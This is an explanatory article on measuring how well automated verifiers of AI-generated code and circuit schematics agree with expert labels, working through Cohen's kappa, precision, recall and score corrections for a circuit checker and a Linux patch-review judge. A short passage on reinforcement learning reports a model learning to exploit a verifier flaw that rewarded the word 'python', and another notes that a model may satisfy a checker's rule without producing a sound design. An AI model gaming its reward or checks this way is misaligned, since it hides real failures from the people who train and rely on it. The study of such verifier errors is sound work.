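# Validating automated verifiers of generated code and designs against expert labels with Cohen's kappa, precision and recall

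## How a verifier's verdicts are compared with expert labels

In research on generated code and designs, a verifier is any automated procedure that gives an item a verdict of pass or fail. The item may be a program, a circuit schematic or a 3D part, and a language model has usually generated it. Verifiers exist because models generate such items far faster than specialists can inspect them. But a verifier is also software, sometimes another language model, and it can pass faulty work or fail sound work. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask a human specialist to judge a sample of the same items as pass or fail, and compare these judgements, called expert labels, with the verifier's verdicts. The statistics for this comparison come largely from medicine and psychology, where researchers also need to compare how two people classify the same cases. The best known of these statistics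 is Cohen's kappa.

### Rule checkers, test suites and AI judges

A rule checker tests an item against fixed conditions. In *PCBSchemaGen*, Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) built one for printed circuit board schematics, which show what each chip's pins connect to. A language model writes a short Python program that compiles into a schematic, and the checker examines the schematic in five layers: basic electrical rules, the role of each pin, templates for the type of circuit, the overall shape of the wiring, and the power supply. To check the shape, it searches the wiring for a known pattern from chip makers' application notes. A design passes only if no layer finds an error. Circuit simulation could not replace these checks because a simulator assumes that the schematic is already correct.

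A test suite compares a program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so its verdict covers only those inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of base-model samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests were also rejecting correct code, which comparing one automated procedure with another would not have revealed.

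An AI judge is a language model that answers a question about the item. The system *FLINT* reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel and reports possible bugs in each one. *Learning From Developers* (2026) uses a second model as a judge to score those reports. The judge receives a reported issue and the fix that kernel developers later made. It then gives a yes or no answer, with a confidence score, on each of four points: whether the issue matches the real root cause, the location in the code, the repair strategy and the technical concepts involved.

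### What depends on a verdict

Benchmark scores are calculated from a verifier's verdicts, so any error in the verdicts also affects the scores. In *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write programs that detect a known type of security flaw. A verifier rebuilds each program, runs it on a vulnerable and a repaired version of the same software, and passes it only if it clears a series of automatic checks and an AI model, Claude Opus 5, also judges it acceptable. The benchmark's main result, an average success rate of 32.30% over 21 combinations of model and agent software, is calculated from these verdicts.

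Training is more exposed to verifier errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model under training produces several answers to one prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the verifier passes two sound ones and one faulty one and fails the other five. The mean is 3/8 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each program that passed, including the faulty one, gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.48, or about +1.3, and each that failed gets about −0.8.

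A verifier's error does more harm if the model can learn to reproduce it. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning down, while a wrong acceptance with a learnable trigger can ruin it. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a flaw that rewarded the word "python", and the share of tasks that the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A comparison with expert labels made before training uses items that no model has yet optimised against the verifier, so a low error rate in that sample is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier will be during training.

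### The course of a validation study

Researchers first sample items at random from everything the verifier has processed, which preserves the proportions of passed and failed items found in use, or take equal numbers of each, called a verdict-balanced sample. Balancing ensures there are enough cases of the rarer verdict to estimate both kinds of error, but it also changes kappa even though the verifier is the same.

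An expert label is blinded if the expert made it without seeing the verifier's verdict. Zou and colleagues gave an independent circuit designer the original task, the generated code and the drawn schematic, but withheld the checker's verdict, the results of its separate layers and the name of the model that had produced the design. An expert who knows that the checker failed a design will look harder for faults than in a design it passed. The expert's labels then agree with the checker's verdicts partly because the verdicts influenced them. No statistic can remove that influence afterwards, and kappa corrects only for agreement by chance. The layer results would also reveal the verdict. The model's name could bias the labels whatever the verifier decided, since an expert may be more lenient with a strong model's work. A study can hide the verdict and still reveal the source of the item, so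 a reader needs to know whether each was hidden.

Hiding earlier judgements from raters is an old precaution. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reanalysed a multiple sclerosis study in which each neurologist reviewed his patients' records without seeing his own earlier summary and diagnosis.

A blinded expert can still be wrong. The circuit designer judged code and a drawing rather than a working board, so the designer and the checker could both miss a fault that appears only when somebody builds the circuit, and their verdicts would then count as agreement.

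After the experts label the items, the researchers count how many have each combination of verdict and label. These counts form a 2 by 2 table called the confusion matrix, and every measure below is calculated from its four cells.

### The measures on one invented table

Take 100 imaginary designs, with "pass" as the positive class.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passes** | 50 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 60 |
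| **Verifier fails** | 5 (false negatives) | 35 (true negatives) | 40 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Here, a verdict is "true" if it matches the expert's label and "false" if it doesn't. The base rate, which is the share of items in a given class in the population of interest, is 55% for sound designs and 45% for faulty ones if the sample represents that population and the expert is right.

Six measures are simple shares of a row or a column:

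| Measure | Share | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the designs the verifier passes, those the expert also passes | 50 / 60 | 0.83 |
| Recall | Of the designs the expert passes, those the verifier also passes | 50 / 55 | 0.91 |
| Specificity | Of the designs the expert fails, those the verifier also fails | 35 / 45 | 0.78 |
| Negative predictive value | Of the designs the verifier fails, those the expert also fails | 35 / 40 | 0.875 |
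| False-accept share | Of the designs the verifier passes, those the expert fails | 10 / 60 | 0.17 |
| False-reject share | Of the designs the verifier fails, those the expert passes | 5 / 40 | 0.125 |

The false-accept share is one minus precision, and the false-reject share is one minus the negative predictive value. Work on training commonly uses different error rates. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability that the verifier rewards an item given that the item is wrong, which here is 10 / 45, or 0.22. The false-accept share divides the same 10 designs by the 60 that the verifier passed. People who rely on a pass verdict need the false-accept share, while the false-positive rate better indicates how the verifier will behave on a different mix of good and bad designs.

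F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.833 × 0.909 / (0.833 + 0.909) = 0.87

Dividing twice the true positives by the sum of twice the true positives and both kinds of error gives the same number: 100 / (100 + 10 + 5) = 0.87.

Observed agreement is the share of designs on which verifier and expert give the same label, (50 + 35) / 100 = 0.85. Chance agreement is the share on which they would still agree if both kept their overall pass rates but labelled independently. The verifier passes 60% of the designs and the expert 55%, so both would pass 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of them and both would fail 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which gives a chance agreement of 0.51.

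Cohen's kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.34 / 0.49 = 0.69

The numerator of kappa is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. In this table, the verifier and the expert achieved about 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

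If these designs made up a benchmark, the model that produced them would score 60% by the verifier's verdicts and 55% by the expert's labels. The scores differ by only five points because the 10 false accepts and 5 false rejects partly cancel. If there were 10 of each, the two scores would match, but one in six of the designs the verifier passed would still be faulty. An accurate benchmark score is therefore no evidence that the individual verdicts are reliable, and it is of little use to someone who wants to train on those verdicts or build one of the designs.

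### Where each measure is blind

Precision does not count the designs a verifier rejects, so a verifier that correctly passes one design out of a thousand and rejects the rest has a precision of 1.0. Recall does not count faulty designs, so a verifier that passes everything has a recall of 1.0, however many of the designs are faulty. A verifier that rejects everything has a specificity of 1.0.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the invented verifier's recall and specificity stay the same but only 100 of 1,000 designs are sound, it passes about 91 of the sound designs and about 200 of the 900 faulty ones. Its precision then drops from 0.83 to 0.31.

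F1 combines precision and recall, neither of which counts the designs that both raters fail. If the table had 35,000 such designs instead of 35, F1 would still be 0.87. This can make F1 misleading. For example, a verifier that passes every design without examining it has a recall of 1.0 and a precision equal to the proportion of designs that are good. If half are good, its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. If 90% are good, its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9 = 0.95.

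A verifier that passes every design has a kappa of 0 whether 50% or 90% of the designs are good, because observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of good designs. Its specificity is also 0 in both cases. Yet its F1 is about 0.95 when 90% of the designs are good, so an F1 of 0.95 reported without specificity, kappa or the base rate could come from a verifier that contributes no information.

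F1 also depends on which verdict counts as positive. With "fail" as the positive class, the invented verifier has a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.78. Its F1 drops from 0.87 to 0.82, while its kappa stays at 0.69.

Kappa's own weakness is that it is symmetric, so it can't show which kind of error a verifier makes. If the numbers of false accepts (10) and false rejects (5) were swapped, observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa would stay the same, although precision would rise to 0.91 and recall would fall to 0.83. *pcbGPT* (2026) describes another system for generating circuit schematics. On 400 runs, its automatic comparator agreed with human grading 97.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.941. In all 10 disagreements, the comparator rejected designs that the expert considered working, because they fell short of its exact-match requirement. A comparator with 10 false accepts and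 no false rejects, and otherwise the same counts, would also have a kappa of 0.941, but it would overstate what the system can do rather than understate it, which is usually worse for a benchmark.

Verifiers differ in which kind of error they make more often. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule checker, against 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language model in the same role. The two kinds of error also affect training differently. For errors that fall at random, the survey gives the strength of the learning signal as one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. This is Youden's index, which equals recall plus specificity minus one. On the invented table it is 0.91 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.69. In an experiment on code generation in which the index was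 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. Even an index built from both error rates doesn't show which error is more common, so the counts of each belong next to any summary number.

### Where kappa and its verbal labels come from

Cohen (1960) introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, published in the journal *Educational and Psychological Measurement*. Earlier work had concentrated on the observed proportion of agreement. Banerjee and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond Kappa* that this proportion does not account for the agreement that would arise by chance even if the raters had no systematic tendency to classify the same subjects alike.

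The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label, as a calculation in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text from the University of York, shows. Pairs of observers on a panel had agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of their ratings of "appropriate" or "inappropriate". If both observers in a pair chose at random with equal probability, they would agree half the time. If each randomly rated 80% of cases "appropriate", they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Without knowing how often the observers gave each rating, a reader cannot tell whether the panel's figures reflect any shared judgement. In a companion text, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, one pair of observers has 68% agreement, which is no better than chance, though it may not sound much worse than another pair's 80%.

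Kappa corrects for chance agreement but does not set a threshold for adequate agreement. Most papers use the scale from Landis and Koch, who labelled values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect". They wanted consistent wording for a single worked example, in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, had classified the same patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", though useful as benchmarks for discussing that example, and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.81 is sufficient for any particular use.

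The labels have nonetheless become standard, and recent work on verifiers uses them as if they were grades. Joseph Fleiss, a biostatistician who worked on kappa with Cohen, later set different thresholds, calling values above 0.75 excellent, 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good, and anything lower poor. The invented verifier, which is "substantial" on the older scale, is "fair to good" on his. Neither scale reflects how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A kappa of 0.69 might be more than enough for ranking two models but far too low for releasing circuit boards to a factory without review.

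Sampling error also makes it harder to place a kappa in one band. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected the earlier formulas for kappa's standard error, which had tended to overstate it. A rough estimate divides the standard error of observed agreement, the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 100 (0.036), by one minus chance agreement (0.49), which gives 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the invented verifier's kappa is then about 0.55 to 0.84, so 100 designs are too few to tell whether its agreement with the expert is "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect".

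### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. When several experts label each item, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, published in 1971. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If four of five experts pass a design, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so that item contributes 0.6. Chance agreement is the square of the overall share of passes plus the square of the overall share of fails. Kappa is then calculated from observed and chance agreement as in Cohen's formula. Because Fleiss' version pools the raters' pass rates and Cohen's keeps them separate, the two can differ slightly even for two raters, although both round to 0.69 on the invented table. Researchers most often use Fleiss' kappa to measure how far the experts agree among themselves. Experts do disagree, and a verifier is unlikely to agree with their labels more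 closely than they agree with each other.

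## A circuit-schematic checker compared with one senior designer

Zou and colleagues compared their schematic checker with one circuit designer and found a kappa of 0.91, "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Half the designs in their sample had passed the checker and half had failed. But on the researchers' own benchmark, the checker passed 94% of runs by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and 12.7% of runs by InternLM3-8B, a small open model. If its verdicts are wrong as often in use as they were in the sample, its kappa on GPT-5.4's designs is only about 0.61.

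### What the checker tests

A test suite compares an output with the right answer, but a schematic has no output until somebody builds or simulates the circuit, which already presupposes a correct schematic. The checker can't compare a schematic with a reference design either, because the system has to handle new requests for which nobody has drawn a correct circuit. The researchers took the checker's rules from chip datasheets and electrical principles, not from the reference programs that exist for PCBBench, their benchmark of 62 hand-written tasks. They froze the checker before writing the tasks for a second benchmark, Open-Schematics-Eval, which has 165 tasks based on public schematics.

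Failures that the researchers logged show what each of the five layers catches:

| Layer | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Electrical rules | A voltage regulator's "enable" pin is on a wire with no voltage source |
| Pin roles | The driver outputs for the upper and lower transistors are swapped |
| Circuit templates | A current-sensing amplifier has no filter capacitor at its input |
| Shape of the wiring | The inductor of a step-down converter is on the supply rail instead of the switching point |
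| Power supply | A transistor's separate sensing connection is joined to its main power connection |

The checker also scores each design from 0 to 1, and only a score of 1 counts as a pass. A pass means that the circuit's structure follows the rules. It does not cover how the circuit behaves in simulation, whether it causes interference or how hot it gets.

When Zou and colleagues ran only the electrical rules, the pass rate rose from 88.1% to 98.3% on easy tasks and from 72.4% to 84.9% on medium and hard ones, so the other layers make the checker considerably stricter. Only comparison with the expert labels can show whether those layers reject the right designs.

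### The sample and the designer's labels

The designer had more than ten years of professional experience and had no part in building the checker, its component library or the benchmarks. As described above, the researchers hid the checker's verdict and the name of the model. The sample had 300 designs from 11 models on PCBBench and nine on Open-Schematics-Eval, with about 50 passed and 50 failed designs in each of three difficulty tiers. An easy task has at most two chips and 15 components, while a hard one may have more than 40 components. With "pass" as the positive class, the pooled results were:

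| | Designer passes | Designer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker passes** | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| **Checker fails** | 4 | 146 | 150 |
| **Total** | 144 | 156 | 300 |

Precision is 140 / 150, or 93.3%, and recall is 140 / 144, or 97.2%. The false-accept share is 6.7% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 11.8%), and the false-reject share is 2.7% (1.0% to 6.7%). These are Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for shares close to zero. The interval for kappa is about 0.86 to 0.95, calculated by the same rough method as for the invented verifier.

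Task difficulty made little difference. Kappa was 0.92 on easy tasks and 0.90 on medium and hard ones. Of the 50 passed designs in each tier, the designer rejected three easy, three medium and four hard ones. The false-accept share was 5.6% on PCBBench and 7.6% on Open-Schematics-Eval, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the second benchmark's wider range of chips. But those percentages correspond to about 4 designs out of 71 and 6 out of 79, so the difference could easily be chance.

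The disagreements were mostly about unusual power circuits. In some, a diode that helps power the upper transistor's driver was reversed, which works only at the specified switching frequency. Others used a controlled transistor for only the lower of two switches, with a diode in the upper path, or had closely coupled transistors share one current-sensing path. An overly strict electrical rule check caused three of the checker's four wrong rejections, and the pin-role layer caused the other. The researchers describe the wrongly accepted designs as mostly borderline but electrically valid, so the designer may have rejected them for failing a stricter standard than the checker's, not because they would not work.

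Most designs that fail the checker have much more obvious faults than this. In logs covering most of the models, 64% to 91% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark and tier, ended in a program that did not run or a breach of the basic electrical rules. If the sample has a similar mix, the low false-reject share mainly shows that the checker and the designer agree about obvious faults. A program that doesn't run also produces no schematic, so the designer could have guessed the verdict on any such program in the sample. Zou and colleagues don't say whether they left these programs out.

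### How balancing fixes chance agreement

In a verdict-balanced sample, the checker passes exactly half the designs. Suppose the designer passes a share e of them. Then the chance that both pass a design is 0.5 × e and the chance that both fail it is 0.5 × (1 − e), which gives

chance agreement = 0.5e + 0.5(1 − e) = 0.5

The designer's share cancels out, so chance agreement is 0.5 however strict or lenient the designer is. Kappa then becomes

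kappa = (observed agreement − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The two agreed on 286 of the 300 designs, or 95.3%, so kappa is 2 × 0.953 − 1 = 0.91.

Kappa can also be written in terms of the checker's errors. Let a be the false-accept share and r the false-reject share. The designer agrees with a share 1 − a of the passes and 1 − r of the fails, and each group makes up half the sample. Observed agreement is therefore 1 − (a + r) / 2, and doubling it and subtracting one gives

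kappa = 1 − a − r = 1 − 0.067 − 0.027 = 0.91

In this design, kappa adds no information beyond observed agreement. "95.3% agreement" and "a kappa of 0.91" are the same result on two scales, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Statisticians use twice the observed agreement minus one as an alternative to Cohen's kappa, called prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. The two normally differ, but they are identical when the sample is balanced by verdict. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, a language model and a researcher agreed on 48 of 53 decisions about which studies to include. Both included well over half of the studies, with the researcher including 38. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 and the adjusted version was 0.81.

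### Kappa at the pass rates met in use

The shares a and r describe what happens after a pass and after a fail. If they stay the same, it is possible to work out the whole confusion matrix for any pass rate. Let p be the checker's pass rate and t the share of designs that the designer would pass:

t = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r

recall = p(1 − a) / t

specificity = (1 − p)(1 − r) / (1 − t)

kappa = 2p(1 − p)(1 − a − r) / (p + t − 2pt)

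When p is 0.5, the last formula reduces to 1 − a − r.

Of 1,000 designs by GPT-5.4, the checker would pass 940, of which about 63 would be faulty in the designer's view. It would fail the other 60, of which about 58 would be faulty. The checker would therefore catch only about 58 of about 121 faulty designs, a specificity of 0.48, compared with 0.94 in the sample. Observed agreement would still be 93.6%, but chance agreement would rise to 83.3%, so kappa would drop to 0.61.

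With InternLM3-8B, the checker passes 127 of 1,000 designs, including about 119 sound ones, and fails 873, including about 23 sound ones. Its specificity is almost perfect, but it misses 23 of 142 sound designs, which gives a recall of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.86. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google with a pass rate of 81.3%, lies between the two:

| If the error shares carry over | InternLM3-8B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 |
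|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's pass rate | 12.7% | 81.3% | 94.0% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Recall | 0.84 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Share the designer would pass | 14.2% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

Medical researchers use the same kind of reweighting when they confirm a diagnosis more often in people with one test result than in people with the other. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a trial that planned to follow up all 85 children a screening test had marked as at risk, but only the first 92 of the 205 it had not. The researchers used Begg and Greenes's method to estimate the outcomes among the other 113 from the outcomes among those 92. Without this step, the test would have seemed to detect a larger share of the affected children than it did.

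Reweighting also magnifies sampling error. Across the interval for GPT-5.4's false-accept share, 3.7% to 11.8%, kappa falls from 0.74 to 0.46. The interval for InternLM3-8B's false-reject share puts recall between 0.67 and 0.93, a wide range because the share is estimated from only four wrongly rejected designs. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, reports the same problem with the Begg and Greenes approach when there are few false negatives.

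### Was balancing the right choice?

Zou and colleagues balanced their sample to "prevent the overall pass-rate distribution from inflating the apparent agreement". This makes sense for raw agreement. A checker that passed 94% of GPT-5.4's designs at random would agree with the designer about 83% of the time, which might look good. In a balanced sample, random verdicts would agree only half the time, so the checker's 95.3% agreement is far better than chance.

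Kappa, however, already subtracts chance agreement, so balancing the sample is not needed to correct for it. With these two error shares, the balanced sample gives a kappa of 0.907, close to the maximum of 0.911, which occurs when the checker passes about 40% of designs. Kappa is lower at the more lopsided pass rates of the strongest and weakest models. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls this dependence on prevalence the major concern about kappa. Balancing the sample leaves the dependence in place and sets prevalence to a favorable value that may not hold in use.

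The better reason to balance the sample is that it supplies enough cases of the rarer verdict. A random sample of 300 designs by GPT-5.4 would contain only about 18 that the checker had failed. Precision and the two error shares each use a single row of the table, so oversampling one verdict does not distort them. Recall, specificity, F1 and kappa combine the rows and need reweighting before they describe any particular model.

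### Why the error shares may not carry over

Reweighting assumes that 6.7% of passes are wrong whichever model made the designs. That is unlikely, because the checker can wrongly pass only a few designs from a model that rarely produces faulty ones. Almost every design from a very weak model is faulty, and even a strict checker will pass some of them.

An alternative is to assume that recall and specificity carry over. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, favour Youden's index, which combines the two, for choosing between AI judges, because precision and F1 are sensitive to class balance. For the circuit checker the index is 0.91. The sample's recall and specificity are also reasonable estimates for the average model, since about 47% of all runs across the two benchmarks ended in a pass, close to the sample's half. But keeping them fixed gives very different results:

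| If recall and specificity carry over | InternLM3-8B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| False-accept share | 47% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| False-reject share | 0.2% | 12% | 45% |
| Share the designer would pass | 6.9% | 82.5% | 96.5% |

GPT-5.4's true score would now be higher than the checker's 94%, not lower, and nearly half of its designs that the checker rejected would be sound. Almost half of the InternLM3-8B designs that passed the checker would be faulty. For GPT-5.4, switching between the two assumptions changes the share of designs that the designer would pass by 8.6 points, about as much as the sampling error in the false-accept share does. Kappa is below 0.91 for all three models under both assumptions.

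Research on code and on question answering suggests that both assumptions are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier and an extended set as the ground truth. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, the strongest. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in AI judges. It used 15 models both to write answers and to check them, and the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Specificity therefore falls as the generating models improve.

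The false-accept share can fall at the same time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that, among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model gets 200 of 1,000 programs right and the tests accept 5% of its 800 wrong ones, 40 of its 240 passes are false accepts, or 17%. If a strong model gets 900 right and the tests accept 30% of its 100 wrong ones, 30 of its 930 passes are false accepts, or 3%. The strong model's wrong programs are six times as likely to pass, but there are so few of them that its passes are more likely to be correct.

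If circuits follow the same pattern, GPT-5.4's false-accept share is below 6.7% and the checker's specificity on GPT-5.4's designs is below 0.94. The designer would then probably pass between 87.9% and 96.5% of those designs. The circuit sample can't narrow this range because its 300 designs come from 20 combinations of model and benchmark, an average of 15 each, and Zou and colleagues do not report the errors by model. Iyengar concludes that a verifier has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

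### Correcting a benchmark score

Zou and colleagues also subtract the checker's false-accept share from their benchmark pass rates, which lowers Gemma-4-31B from 81.3% to 74.6% and GPT-5.4 from 94.0% to 87.3%. They call the results lower bounds.

The subtraction goes too far, because 6.7% is a share of the passed designs and not of all designs. For Gemma-4-31B, the false accepts come to 0.813 × 6.7, or about 5.4 points. The 18.7% of runs that failed also include some sound designs, which add back 0.187 × 2.7, or 0.5 points. The full correction is

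0.813 × (1 − 0.067) + 0.187 × 0.027 = 0.764

or 76.4%, nearly two points above the published figure. For InternLM3-8B, subtraction would cut the score from 12.7% to 6.0%, while the full correction raises it to 14.2%. With these shares, any model with a pass rate below about 29% gains more from the false rejects than it loses from the false accepts.

The published figures are lower bounds only if the false-accept share is really 6.7%. The researchers write that agreement with the designer "bounds" the false-accept rate at 6.7%, but that number is an estimate whose interval extends to 11.8%. At 11.8%, the corrected score for Gemma-4-31B is about 72%.

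Studies of AI judges usually correct scores with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, a judge's passes consist of the sound items it recognises and the faulty ones it misses:

p = recall × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with recall and specificity estimated from a set of items with known labels. These estimates need care when the sample is balanced by verdict. With the sample's raw recall of 0.972 and specificity of 0.936, the formula gives 82.5% for Gemma-4-31B, the score in the second table. With the reweighted values of 0.993 and 0.77, it gives 76.4% again. The difference comes entirely from what the user assumes about the checker's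 errors on that model.

Zou and colleagues report that their correction preserves the ranking of the models. This is inevitable, because the correction subtracts the same number from every score. The full correction also preserves the ranking when it uses the same error shares for every model. Only errors that differ between models can change the order, and some of the scores are very close. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 94.0%, so their order would reverse if Gemini's false-accept share were about a third of a percentage point higher than GPT-5.4's.

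Such reversals do happen. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to compare two models on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden's index of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of the biology comparisons, correcting with the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. The size of this mistake is roughly proportional to one divided by the index. The circuit checker's index of 0.91 therefore amplifies it little, but a high index does not make the error rates equal across models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption, applying an AI classifier's error rates, measured on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews, to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

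### Four attempts with the same checker

In the pass rates above, a run counts as a pass if the checker accepts any of up to four designs from the model. Before each new attempt, the model receives a message identifying the fault in its last design and often the pin. Averaged over 11 models on PCBBench, the pass rate was 39.2% with one attempt and 65.6% with up to four, so about 40% of the passes depended on the later attempts.

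Extra attempts also give faulty designs more chances to get through. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of faulty designs and a model produces only faulty designs for a task. One attempt has a 5% chance of a false accept, while four independent attempts have a chance of 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of at least one.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for independent attempts at one task. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt and c the chance that the attempt is both accepted and correct. The chance of ending with a correct, accepted answer after N attempts is

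(c / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is precision, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which grows with N. So for any single task, more attempts produce more passes, and each pass is just as likely to be correct as before.

Over a whole benchmark, the quality of accepted designs drops with more attempts, because the model soon finishes the tasks it can solve and later passes come increasingly from tasks it can't. If the model above cannot solve half of the tasks and solves the other half on 50% of attempts, and the checker accepts 97% of sound designs, the false-accept share is 13% after one attempt and 21% after four. Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on HumanEval, where false positives became more common with more attempts.

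In the circuit system the attempts are not independent, and the checker's messages help more than repetition does. With four separate attempts and no messages, Gemma-4-31B passed 60.5% of the time overall and 6.7% on hard tasks. With messages it reached 81.3% and 47.1%. The same checker writes the messages and decides whether the design passes, so a message may lead the model to a sound circuit or only to one that satisfies the rule it broke. Zou and colleagues argue that the second outcome is unlikely because a design has to satisfy all five layers and the rules do not come from the benchmark's tasks. That makes crude tricks harder, but a circuit could still pass with a fault that none of the layers covers.

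The designer's labels could be used to test this. If the false-accept share is higher among designs that passed on a later attempt, the messages or the repeated attempts are letting faults through. The researchers do not report which attempt each sampled design passed on. If first-attempt passes make up a larger share of the sample than of the final results, 6.7% may be too low for the benchmark scores.

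### What one designer's labels leave open

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes agreement with a gold standard, often called validity, from agreement between two raters without one, often called reliability. The circuit study uses one designer's judgement as the gold standard, so its kappa measures validity on the assumption that the designer is correct. It does not show how consistently designers judge schematics. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, which also relied on one person's labels, states this limit explicitly.

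Specialists might well differ on the designs where the checker and the designer disagreed. One designer may reject a diode arrangement that works only at a particular switching frequency, while another accepts it because the task specifies that frequency. The checker passed ten designs that the designer rejected. If a second designer passed five of those ten and agreed with the first about everything else, the false-accept share would halve to 3.3% and kappa would rise to 0.94. If a stricter designer instead failed ten of the 140 designs that both the checker and the first designer had passed, the share would double to 13.3% and kappa would fall to 0.84. The published confidence intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of designs but not from the choice of designer.

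Building a circuit tests a design more directly than getting another opinion. Zou and colleagues had one accepted design, a 5,000-watt power converter, laid out and manufactured, and it met its specification the first time they switched it on. This shows that a design the checker accepts can work, but a single board is almost no evidence of how often accepted designs fail. Having a second blinded designer label the same 300 designs would have cost far less than building them, and would have shown whether 0.91 is close to the agreement between two designers.

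## An AI checker of Linux patch reviews compared with 80 human judgements

The researchers tested the AI judge in FLINT, a system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, against 80 human judgements for each of two Google models. They do not say who made these judgements. This evidence is thinner than that for the circuit checker, where the designer labelled 300 designs without seeing the checker's verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.925. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.475, which rose to 0.809 when the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts.

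### What the judge decides

FLINT works from rules that a language model extracted from 177 email discussions among kernel developers. Filtering and merging reduced 5,211 raw rules to 1,029. For each patch (a proposed change), FLINT looks up the code that the patch touches, picks the relevant rules and has a language model list possible issues. It then drops any issue that a later patch in the same series resolves.

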